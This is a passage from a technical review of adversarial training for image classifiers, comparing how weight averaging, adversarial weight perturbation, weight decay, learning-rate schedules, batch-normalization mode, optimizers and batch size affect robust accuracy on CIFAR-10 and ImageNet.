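They suggested that averaging acts like an ensemble, a group of networks that make predictions together, and works best when all the members are equally good. Mixup let them test this because it kept robust accuracy steady late in training. Mixup had a lower peak robust accuracy than the standard random crops without averaging, but did better than them once averaging was added.

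Gowal and colleagues' results fit this idea less well. If it were right, averaging should have helped more with extra images, which largely prevent robust overfitting, but the gain was only about half as large. The runs with extra images also differed in batch size and length and started from a much higher robust accuracy, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the idea.

Using the averaged weights during training is riskier than using them only for evaluation. Pan found that in single-step training, constantly pulling the current weights toward their average, even at moderate strength, ruined the run.

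### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* proposes a more direct way to reach flat minima, known as AWP. It attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l$$

For each batch, the program first computes adversarial examples with PGD. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. With $\gamma=0.005$, each layer's weights can change by at most 0.5% of their norm. The program computes the training gradient at these altered weights, then restores the original weights and applies the gradient to them. This adds one forward and backward pass to the usual eleven and increases training time by about 8%.

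On a ResNet-18, AWP raised the best robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39%, so it improved on early stopping, which the penalties, cutout and mixup did not. It also made the choice of checkpoint matter less. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 27.22% at the best checkpoint to 20.82% at the last with plain PGD training, but only from 30.71% to 30.28% with AWP.

Random weight changes did not have the same benefit as AWP. They barely affected robust accuracy up to $\gamma=0.3$ and reduced it from 0.6 upward. AWP can also be too strong. At $\gamma=0.02$, it gave the flattest loss of any value tested but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

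The improvement is smaller under AutoAttack. On WRN-34-10, AWP raised the accuracy of plain PGD training from 52.60% to 54.04%, close to the gain Gowal and colleagues got from weight averaging on a different network. The gain for TRADES appears larger, from 53.08% to 56.17%, but 53.08% is also the AutoAttack result for the original TRADES network. If that older network is the baseline, part of the gain could come from the newer training recipe.

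### Nineteen training variants with and without early stopping

Stutz and colleagues tested many of these methods with the same ResNet-18 setup, both after 150 epochs and with early stopping. These are some of their AutoAttack results, converted from error rates:

| Training | End of training | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| MART | 39.0% | 45.3% |
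| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Self-supervision | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% |

At the end of training, plain PGD training had the lowest robust accuracy of the 19 variants, 9.2 points below the best one that used no extra images. With early stopping, it ranked eleventh and the gap shrank to 1.6 points. These accuracies come from only 1,000 test images, so 1.6 points is 16 images, and the order of the leading variants is uncertain.

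Early stopping reversed some rankings. Self-supervision, which adds a training task that needs no class labels, was 5.7 points ahead of plain PGD training when both ran to the end but 2.2 points behind when both stopped early.

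## Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule (2020 onward)

Two methods can both stop early and still give misleading results if their weight decay differs. The three values in common use, 1e-4, 2e-4 and 5e-4, look close enough to ignore. Pang and colleagues tried all three with plain PGD training:

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1e-4 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
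| WRN-34-10 | 2e-4 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5e-4 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 1e-4 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 2e-4 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5e-4 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

On WRN-34-10, the highest weight decay beats the lowest by 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 under AutoAttack. Doubling the network's width takes far more compute and adds only 1.07 points under AutoAttack at a weight decay of 5e-4. The gain from weight decay is very unlikely to be due to chance, since repeated TRADES runs in the same study varied by only a few tenths of a point. Raising the weight decay in TRADES from 2e-4 to 5e-4 adds between 2.0 and 3.8 points under AutoAttack.

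### Why clean accuracy hides the effect

The three WRN-34-10 networks differ by only 0.27 points in clean accuracy, and the one trained with a weight decay of 2e-4 has the highest. Someone who tuned weight decay for clean accuracy would choose that value and lose 3.5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Tuning with ordinary training would not help either, because Pang and colleagues found that all three values then led to similar final accuracy. They trace the popularity of 2e-4 in adversarial training to Mądry and colleagues, whereas 5e-4 is common elsewhere in deep learning.

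Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) had given a similar warning about ordinary training in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. The inventors of batch normalization had suggested reducing other regularization when using it, since test accuracy did not suffer. Galloway and colleagues argued that robustness could suffer even so. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, batch normalization raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points but lowered accuracy under PGD by 17 points.

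Badly timed learning-rate cuts are unlikely to explain the whole effect of weight decay on robustness. The learning curves show that with a smaller value, the network learns faster at first and robust overfitting begins earlier, so a schedule that first cuts the learning rate at epoch 100 may suit 5e-4 but come too late for the smaller values. Pang and colleagues checked this by moving the cuts to epochs 40 and 45 for the two smaller values, just before those networks started to overfit. The networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one trained with 5e-4 but remained less robust. However, Pang and colleagues tried only one alternative schedule.

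### How an earlier sweep missed it

Rice and colleagues had already tested weight decay values of 5e-4, 5e-3, 1e-2, 5e-2, 5e-1 and 5. With early stopping, the best value improved on their default by only 0.3 points.

Pang and colleagues point out that this range is coarse, but its starting point is a larger problem. The lowest value in the sweep is the highest of the three that other papers used, so even a much finer search over the same range would have missed the losses at 1e-4 and 2e-4. The sweep suited Rice and colleagues' question of whether a stronger penalty could replace early stopping, but it could not show that their default was already much better than the value in the TRADES code.

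### Sudden and gradual cuts in the learning rate

Rice and colleagues also compared five learning-rate schedules, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

- Piecewise: 0.1, divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150, for 200 epochs.
- Multiple steps: 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs.
- Linear: 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight decline to 0.01 over the next 50, then 50 more at 0.01.
- Cyclic: a peak of 0.2 two fifths of the way through 200 epochs.
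- Cosine: a smooth decline from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs.

Robust overfitting occurred with all five. The piecewise schedule had the highest peak in robust accuracy, and every smoother schedule had a lower one.

This is probably because a cut in the learning rate has two effects that take different amounts of time. Large updates keep the weights bouncing around a good solution. Smaller updates let the weights settle almost at once, but they also let the network start memorizing its training images, which takes longer. After a sudden cut, there is a short period when the weights have settled and the network has not yet memorized much. During a gradual decline, the network starts memorizing before the weights have fully settled. Rice and colleagues inferred from their curves that the sudden cut matters, and did not test this explanation. But Gowal and colleagues reached high robust accuracy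 while the learning rate was still high by averaging the weights, which also cancels the bouncing, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

Rice and colleagues then tuned the piecewise schedule, changing one setting at a time from a rate of 0.1 before the first cut, 0.01 after it, and a cut at epoch 100. Each pair of columns below shows one setting and the best robust accuracy during training:

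| Rate before the cut | Best accuracy | Rate after the cut | Best accuracy | Epoch of the cut | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 52.6% | 0.006 | 54.0% | 60 | 52.6% |
| 0.08 | 53.3% | 0.008 | 53.9% | 70 | 52.7% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% | 0.01 | 53.3% | 80 | 53.1% |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 0.03 | 52.2% | 90 | 52.7% |
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 0.05 | 50.7% | 100 | 53.3% |

A lower learning rate after the cut gives a higher peak throughout the range tested. The size of the cut doesn't explain this, because the largest cut in the table, from 0.5 to 0.01, gives the worst result. The epoch of the cut makes little difference. The best setting gains 0.7 points over the default, but Rice and colleagues chose it by test accuracy, so the true gain may be smaller.

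The advantage of a sudden learning-rate cut also depends on saving the best checkpoint. In an experiment with single-step training, a 50-epoch cyclic schedule ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the 46.3% peak of a 200-epoch piecewise schedule. The shorter run finished before overfitting set in, so it needed no early stopping. However, its length had to be chosen carefully, because fewer epochs left the network undertrained and more led to overfitting.

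### How weight decay might increase robustness

Pang and colleagues suggest that a suitable weight decay moves the decision boundary farther from the images. They plotted slices of the input space around some test images, with the direction of a PGD attack along one axis and a random direction along the other. The region of correct predictions was larger with a weight decay of 5e-4 than with 1e-4. This nearly restates the finding that the network trained with 5e-4 is more robust, because a network is robust at an image if no boundary lies within the allowed perturbation. A more robust network must therefore have larger margins on more images, and the slices don't show how weight decay produces them.

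#### A higher effective learning rate

Batch normalization rescales the output of the layer before it, so halving all the weights in that layer leaves the predictions practically unchanged. This complicates the usual idea that small weights make a network simpler. Weight decay still affects training because it shrinks the weights, which makes each update larger relative to them. With learning rate $\eta$, weights $w$ and gradient $g$, one update changes the weights by a fraction $\eta\|g\|/\|w\|$ of their size.

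This fraction tends toward a value that depends on the weight decay $\lambda$. Because the scale of $w$ has no effect on the loss, the gradient is at right angles to $w$, and each gradient step makes $w$ slightly longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. Leaving out momentum, the two effects balance when

$$2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2=\eta^2\|g\|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

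At a learning rate of 0.1, each update changes the weights by about 0.45% with a weight decay of 1e-4 and by 1% with 5e-4. The weaker decay therefore acts like a lower learning rate. This is consistent with the learning curves, in which the network with weaker decay fits the training images sooner and starts to overfit sooner.

If this were the whole explanation, only the product of learning rate and weight decay would matter during the main part of training. A network with a weight decay of 1e-4 should then do as well as one with 5e-4 if its learning rate were five times as high. Neither Pang's nor Rice's experiments include that comparison. In the table above, robust accuracy falls when the initial rate is well below or well above 0.1. This is consistent with either a best value for the product or a best value for the learning rate alone.

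#### Smaller scores

The last layer of these networks has no batch normalization after it, so weight decay can shrink the raw scores and make the network less confident. Smaller scores can also make PGD less effective, as they do in networks trained with heavy label smoothing. There is some evidence of this on WRN-34-10, where the gain from the higher weight decay is 1.4 points larger under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack, the better test. About a fifth of the gain therefore disappears under AutoAttack, and about a quarter does on WRN-34-20.

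However, most of the gain remains under AutoAttack. Lower confidence is unlikely to explain it, because label smoothing lowers confidence directly and added less than one point in the same study.

#### A smoother loss

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, connect these settings to the shape of the loss around each image. They cite earlier work that links the product of learning rate and weight decay to the sharpness of the minimum that training reaches, and other studies suggesting that flatter minima give smoother decision boundaries. They also use a bound on the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss by an amount $c$:

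$$\|\delta\|\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|g_x\|}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g_x\|^3}$$

Here $g_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image and $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss. The guaranteed distance to a harmful perturbation grows as the curvature decreases.

Their experiments mostly concern networks without adversarial training and attackers who can't see the weights. Raising the learning rate improved robustness by up to 28% against attackers who repeatedly query the network. Lowering it improved robustness by up to 64% against attackers who make adversarial examples on another network. They also attribute the second result to smoothness, because examples made on one smooth network work better on another. So a setting that makes the loss smoother can help against one attack and hurt against another. Testing whether smoothness also explains the gains in adversarially trained networks would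 require measuring the curvature at each weight decay.

### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, replaced the fixed value with one that changes at every update:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla w_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

The numerator is the norm of the cross-entropy gradient and the denominator is the norm of the weights, both over the whole network. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}=0.022$, the pull toward zero always has 2.2% of the gradient's norm. If the gradient has norm 1, the weight decay coefficient $\lambda_t$ is about 0.0006 for weights of norm 35 and 0.003 for weights of norm 7. The program smooths $\lambda_t$ slightly over time and treats it as a constant when computing gradients, so the rule adds almost no computation.

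They compared this with the best fixed value found in a search, using seven-step PGD training and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They used WRN-28-10 for the first three datasets below and ResNet-18 for the others. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes.

| Dataset | Best fixed weight decay | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 45.19% | 50.03% |
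| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 22.53% | 27.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.00211 | 16.73% | 19.74% |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 44.16% | 47.10% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.00089 | 78.73% | 79.24% |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 32.35% | 39.22% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy also rose, from 84.31% to 87.08%, and the norm of the weights fell from 35.6 to 7.1.

Ghiasi and colleagues think the rule works because it penalizes the weights more when the gradient is large, which keeps the network from fitting difficult or mislabeled images. The balance calculation above suggests that the rule may also help by acting partly as a different learning-rate schedule. With adaptive weight decay, the relative change per update in a batch-normalized layer tends toward $2\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}$, or 4.4%, whatever the learning rate. (This again leaves out momentum and treats the layer as the whole network.) With the best fixed weight decay, the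 change would be 1.3% at a learning rate of 0.1, and less as the rate declines.

Their results for ordinary training fit this idea. At a learning rate of 1.0, ten times their usual value, a CIFAR-100 network reached 77.6% clean accuracy with adaptive weight decay and 7.9% with a fixed weight decay of 5e-4.

#### A weak baseline

Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the fixed baseline's weight decay carefully, trying up to twice as many values as for the adaptive method, but the baseline is still weak. Its 45.19% on CIFAR-10 is below the 48.51% of Pang's much smaller ResNet-18. Even the adaptive network, at 50.03%, is below Pang's WRN-34-10 with a fixed weight decay of 5e-4, although Pang's network is somewhat deeper. Ghiasi and colleagues trained on only 90% of the images and used a cosine schedule for 200 epochs. Rice's comparison had found a lower peak accuracy with a cosine schedule than with sudden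 cuts in the learning rate.

Their own results for different training lengths show how much the schedule matters. These are AutoAttack accuracies for WRN-28-10, with a new search for the best fixed value at each length:

| Epochs | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 23.4% | 26.7% |
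| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 26.4% |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% | 22.3% | 26.4% |

The baseline with fixed weight decay does best with 50 epochs, where adaptive weight decay gains only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 instead of more than 4. When each method is trained for its best number of epochs, the gain is 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. These gains are well below the headline figures but still useful for a one-line change. The comparison does not show how much adaptive weight decay would add to a piecewise schedule with early stopping.

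Tuning mattered just as much when Ghiasi and colleagues added ASAM, an optimizer that seeks flat minima. On CIFAR-100, ASAM with a fixed weight decay of 5e-4 reached 22.55% accuracy under AutoAttack. Retuning the fixed value raised this to 26.38%, and adaptive weight decay reached 29.54%. Retuning therefore accounted for more than half of the seven-point gap between the 5e-4 setting and adaptive weight decay.

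For CIFAR-10, they compared adaptive weight decay and ASAM with another paper's reported results for eight methods. Their network scored 54.04%, ahead of TRADES at 53.40% and plain PGD training at 48.46%. Pang's plain training scored nearly four points higher than that PGD baseline on a network of similar size, so part of the lead over plain training comes from the baseline's settings.

### Weight decay on ImageNet

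A sweep on ImageNet gave a very different picture. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, adversarially trained two newer kinds of network for 50 epochs at a perturbation limit of 4/255. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and ConvNeXt-T is a modernized convolutional network. They varied weight decay and label smoothing around their defaults of 0.05 and 0.1:

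| Setting | ViT-S, robust accuracy | ConvNeXt-T, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.005 | 44.0% | 47.2% |
| Weight decay 0.05 | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 37.2% | 27.5% |
| Label smoothing 0 | 44.0% | 47.4% |
| Label smoothing 0.1 | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| Label smoothing 0.2 | 44.2% | 47.3% |

Dividing weight decay by ten made almost no difference in Singh and colleagues' experiments, whereas Pang's WRN-34-10 lost nearly six points when weight decay was divided by five. Label smoothing hardly mattered either. Singh and colleagues summarize these results in their main text as showing no impact on robustness, which is too strong, since ConvNeXt-T lost 20 points at the largest weight decay.

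These weight decay values can't be compared directly with those for CIFAR-10 because Singh and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. At their highest learning rate, 0.001, a weight decay of 0.05 removes 0.005% of each weight per update. Pang's 5e-4, the usual setting on CIFAR-10, removes the same share at a learning rate of 0.1, before accounting for momentum. Momentum makes the decay in Pang's setting about ten times stronger over time.

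The difference in sensitivity could come from the data, the length of training or the architecture. An experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues is evidence against architecture as the main reason. They used Free training on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a conventional batch-normalized network. The best fixed weight decay value they report was 5e-6, a hundredth of the usual value for CIFAR-10. Adaptive weight decay raised robust accuracy only from 26.71% to 26.84%. They say that networks underfit ImageNet, so weight decay has little overfitting to prevent. But the fixed values they list run only from 4e-6 to 7e-6, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger change would matter.

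How often a network trains on each image probably matters more than the number of updates. Singh's networks and Pang's both trained for roughly 45,000 updates, but Singh's trained on each image 50 times and Pang's up to 110 times. Singh's networks also started from weights from ordinary training and used much heavier augmentation, which makes images harder to memorize.

Shorter training reduces the effect on CIFAR-10 as well. When Pang and colleagues raised weight decay from 2e-4 to 5e-4 on WRN-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 3.47 points with 110 epochs of PGD training, 1.07 points with 15 epochs of single-step training, and 1.42 points with 24 epochs of Free training. These methods also use different attacks and schedules, so training length may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

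However, a small dataset does not always need strong weight decay. The best fixed value Ghiasi and colleagues found for SVHN was 5e-7, almost none, even though SVHN's standard training set has only about 73,000 images and Rice and colleagues saw clear robust overfitting on it. Pan and Yao's benchmark uses 5e-4 for every method and dataset, but that value may suit some datasets much better than others.

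## Batch-normalization mode, optimizer, batch size and warm-up (2020 onward)

The TRADES code and Rice's differ in batch-normalization mode as well as weight decay. During the training attack, the TRADES code uses eval mode and Rice's uses train mode. According to Pang and colleagues, Mądry's code also uses train mode.

### What the attack does to the stored statistics

For each channel, a batch-normalization layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

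$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

In train mode, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch, the layer also uses the batch mean $\mu_B$ to update a running average,

$$\mu_R\leftarrow(1-m)\,\mu_R+m\,\mu_B$$

with $m$ commonly set to 0.1, and it does the same for the spread. Eval mode leaves the running averages unchanged.

Testing uses the running averages, so it could matter which images went into them. With ten-step PGD in train mode, each weight update involves eleven passes through the network, and every pass changes the averages. The ten attack passes see the images after zero to nine attack steps. Only the last pass, which trains the weights, sees the finished adversarial examples. A batch's weight in the average falls by a factor of 0.9 with each later pass, so the training passes together have a long-run share of

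$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^{11}}\approx 0.146$$

About 15% of the stored statistics therefore come from finished adversarial examples and 85% from attack passes. If the attack runs in eval mode, all of them come from finished examples.

Train mode also makes the stored statistics depend mostly on the latest batch of 128 images. That batch accounts for 69% of them after its eleven passes, compared with 10% in eval mode.

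Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode because the intermediate steps could blur the stored picture of adversarial images. They compared the two modes on six networks with plain PGD training:

| Network | Clean, train mode | Clean, eval mode | AutoAttack, train mode | AutoAttack, eval mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 83.48% | 48.51% | 48.75% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% | 84.11% | 48.72% | 48.95% |
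| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 86.33% | 51.58% | 51.24% |
| GoogleNet | 83.97% | 85.26% | 48.73% | 48.83% |
| DPN26 | 83.67% | 84.56% | 48.50% | 48.30% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 87.38% | 52.19% | 51.93% |

Eval mode raised clean accuracy on all six networks, by 0.89 to 1.91 points. A single one-point gain would be weak evidence, because clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.20 points across Gowal and colleagues' ten repeated runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for gains on all six networks, and clean accuracy also rose in all eight of Pang's comparisons with TRADES. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose on three networks and fell on three, by at most 0.34 points, so the attack's mode probably explains very little of the five-point difference in robust accuracy between the TRADES settings and Rice's.

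Blurring doesn't explain well why eval mode gives higher clean accuracy. Half-finished attacks should resemble clean images more than finished ones do, so train mode's blurred statistics ought to suit clean images better. The noisier statistics of train mode may matter more, or eval mode may weaken the attack slightly. The training pass normalizes with the current batch, so an attack that uses the running averages targets a slightly different network from the one being trained. Pang and colleagues' experiments don't separate these effects. Recomputing the running averages after training, on the same images for both networks, would show whether the stored statistics are responsible.

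### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

The concern about mixed batch-normalization statistics goes back to *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019), which trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255. Training on adversarial images alone gave 39.2% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack aimed at a random wrong class. Adding the clean version of each image lowered this to 20.9%. Under a ten-step attack, the network trained on the mixture scored higher, at 56.2% compared with 52.5%, so the weaker attack made the less robust network look better.

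Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalization. They found that the running statistics for clean and adversarial images differed clearly, and argued that a layer shared by both cannot estimate either well. With separate batch-normalization layers for the two kinds of image, the model trained on the mixture reached 38.3% robust accuracy when tested with the adversarial layers. Group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, gave 39.0% robust accuracy and 67.5% clean accuracy, compared with 62.3% clean accuracy for training on adversarial images alone.

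Separate layers differ in two ways, since each set has its own statistics and its own learned scale and shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested the two differences separately. (This is not the group behind TRADES.) They trained ResNet-18 networks on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images with Pang's default settings, and tested with the adversarial layers where there were two sets:

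| Batch-normalization layers | PGD-10 at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Separate statistics only | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Separate scale and shift only | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Both separate | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |

PGD-10 almost completely misses the failure of the shared layers. Xie and Yuille had reported that mixed training was safe with ordinary batch normalization at 8/255, and cited work suggesting the same for small datasets such as CIFAR-10. The 7.03% accuracy under AutoAttack shows that mixed training with ordinary batch normalization is not always safe.

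At 16/255, separate scale and shift parameters recover all of the lost robustness, while separate statistics recover less than half. At 8/255, either change recovers most of it, so the authors overstate their results when they call them a thorough refutation of the earlier claims about statistics.

A stronger objection to the difference Xie and Yuille recorded between clean and adversarial images is that they measured the two sets of statistics in layers with different scales and shifts, which change the signals that reach later layers. With the same scales and shifts, the statistics were nearly identical. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed a trained network's adversarial statistics on clean images, its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 went from 46.19% to 46.55%. If clean images work as well as finished adversarial examples for computing the statistics, half-finished ones probably do too, which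 would explain why the batch-normalization mode used during the attack hardly affected robustness in Pang's experiments.

Mixing in clean images brought no overall benefit here, even with separate layers. The best network in the table is 2.3 points less robust under AutoAttack than Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, which trained on adversarial images alone, and its clean accuracy is only 0.25 points higher. Separate layers also require choosing which set to use at test time, when nobody knows whether an image has been attacked. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids this choice by using the clean layers only during training.

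In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 designed to work without normalization layers on clean and adversarial ImageNet images. It reached 74.06% clean accuracy and 9.36% under a shortened AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 59.28% and 6.23% for a network with ordinary batch normalization. The gain in clean accuracy is large, but the baseline used the same batch-normalization layers for clean and adversarial images, a setup that had already done badly in Xie and Yuille's tests. Plain PGD training would be a fairer baseline, but the main comparisons leave it out.

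Xie and Yuille improved robustness with a simpler change to batch normalization that added no layers. For the last ten epochs, they trained with the running averages instead of batch statistics, so that the network behaved the same way in training and testing. When they trained only on adversarial images, this raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. The change helped in all twelve settings they tried, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. Pang's comparison switches modes only during the attack, so it doesn't show whether training the last epochs with running averages would help on CIFAR-10.

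### Optimizers

Pang and colleagues also compared optimizers. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, and gradient centralization subtracts the mean from each gradient. Adam and AdamW adapt the step size for each weight.

| Optimizer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.52% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
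| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 82.83% | 48.22% | 86.80% | 51.93% |
| SGD with gradient centralization | 82.77% | 48.33% | 86.70% | 51.75% |
| Adam | 83.20% | 44.04% | 81.00% | 46.52% |
| AdamW | 81.68% | 42.39% | 80.72% | 45.79% |

The versions of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are within half a point of each other in accuracy under AutoAttack. Adam and AdamW are 4.5 to 6.4 points less accurate than SGD with momentum under the same attack, although Adam has the highest clean accuracy on ResNet-18.

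Pang and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence against Adam and AdamW, because they tried only one initial learning rate for them, 0.0001, with a schedule that suited SGD. AdamW may also have had almost no weight decay. At each update, it shrinks each weight by the learning rate times the weight decay, so if they kept their default weight decay of 5e-4, the total shrinkage over about 43,000 updates was 0.2%. Gowal and colleagues lost 5.06 points of robust accuracy when they removed weight decay from SGD training, so missing weight decay could account for much of AdamW's deficit. Singh and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks using AdamW with a weight decay a hundred times higher than 5e-4.

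### Batch size

Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs at every batch size, so a batch four times as large meant a quarter as many weight updates. The linear scaling rule compensates by multiplying the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. These are their PGD-10 accuracies with a fixed initial learning rate of 0.1 and with the scaled rate:

| Batch size | ResNet-18, fixed | ResNet-18, scaled | WRN-34-10, fixed | WRN-34-10, scaled |
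|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 53.58% | 53.58% | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| 256 | 52.20% | 52.52% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 50.69% | 53.36% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

On WRN-34-10, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowers robust accuracy by 6.4 points at a fixed learning rate, but by only 1.1 points when the learning rate is scaled with batch size. Clean accuracy rises slightly at the fixed rate, so again it can't be used to detect the drop in robustness.

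Weaker weight decay may explain much of the drop at the fixed learning rate, because a quarter as many updates at the same rate shrink the weights only a quarter as much in total. WRN-34-10 scored 50.17% with 512 images per batch, close to the 49.45% it scored with the usual batch size and a fifth of the usual weight decay. With 256 images per batch, which halves the shrinkage, it scored 52.90%, compared with 52.08% at two fifths of the usual weight decay.

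A batch size of 128 does best in both columns for both networks, but the other training settings had been chosen for that size. When Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs, batches of 512 gave the highest robust accuracy, 51.68%, compared with 50.80% for 128, 50.74% for 256 and 50.60% for 1,024. Their version of the scaling rule left the learning rate at 0.1 for 256 images. That choice lowered the accuracy of Pang's WRN-34-10 by 3.7 points under PGD-10 but barely lowered that of Gowal's network, perhaps because the longer training gave it nearly twice as many updates.

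Gowal and colleagues point out that batch size can affect the attack too. In train mode, the batch statistics change as each attack step alters the images, so each image's perturbation depends partly on the other images in the batch. On ImageNet, however, Xie and Yuille found only a 1.4-point spread in robust accuracy between batch sizes of 512 and 8,192.

### Warm-up and weaker training attacks

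Warm-up made almost no difference when Pang and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. They raised either the learning rate or the perturbation limit from zero to its full value over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. All twelve runs scored 0.03 to 0.49 points lower under AutoAttack than the same network trained without warm-up. Each network's six runs share a single baseline, so this pattern could arise if both baselines happened to score slightly high.

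Stopping the attack early on individual images had a larger effect. In the version they tested, PGD stops soon after the network misclassifies an image, and the limit on extra steps rises by one at each of two set epochs. Unlike perturbation warm-up, which weakens the attack only at the start of training, this rule can also shorten attacks late in training. On ResNet-18, the three schedules they tried raised clean accuracy by 3.2 to 4.0 points and lowered PGD-10 accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.9 points. AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points, so testing only with PGD-10 would understate the loss of robustness.

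### Pang's recommended recipe

From these tests, Pang and colleagues put together a baseline recipe for CIFAR-10:

- SGD with momentum, batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 5e-4
- eval-mode batch normalization during the attack
- no warm-up
- possibly label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and a smooth activation function
- a network with residual connections, the shortcuts used in ResNets

The table below shows how far their combined changes fall short of the sum of the separate effects. The last column gives what WRN-34-10 would have scored if each change had kept the effect it had alone:

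| Changes to the default recipe | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack if effects added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 52.19% | – |
| Smooth activation, smoothing of 0.1 | 86.42% | 53.01% | 53.25% |
| Smooth activation, smoothing of 0.2 | 86.10% | 52.91% | 53.51% |
| Smooth activation, smoothing of 0.1, eval mode | 86.34% | 52.21% | 52.99% |
| Smooth activation, smoothing of 0.2, eval mode | 86.98% | 52.10% | 53.25% |

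With all the optional parts included, the recommended recipe is no more robust than the default. On WRN-34-20 too, the full recipe scored 53.23% and 53.26%, compared with 53.26% for the default. Eval mode lowered AutoAttack accuracy on WRN-34-10 by 0.26 points on its own but by 0.8 points when combined with smoothing and a smooth activation. These are single runs, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain.

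The full recipe has 0.3 to 0.9 points higher clean accuracy than the default on both networks. But it is more robust than many older settings mainly because of its weight decay of 5e-4, which was already in the default.

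## Do TRADES and other losses still win under equal settings? (2020 onward)

Rice and colleagues concluded that plain PGD training with early stopping matches newer methods, but they trained it with a weight decay of 5e-4 and TRADES with only 2e-4. Two studies from October 2020 used equal weight decay and found that TRADES was more robust, by roughly one or two points on wide networks, but had lower clean accuracy.

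### Three losses with one recipe

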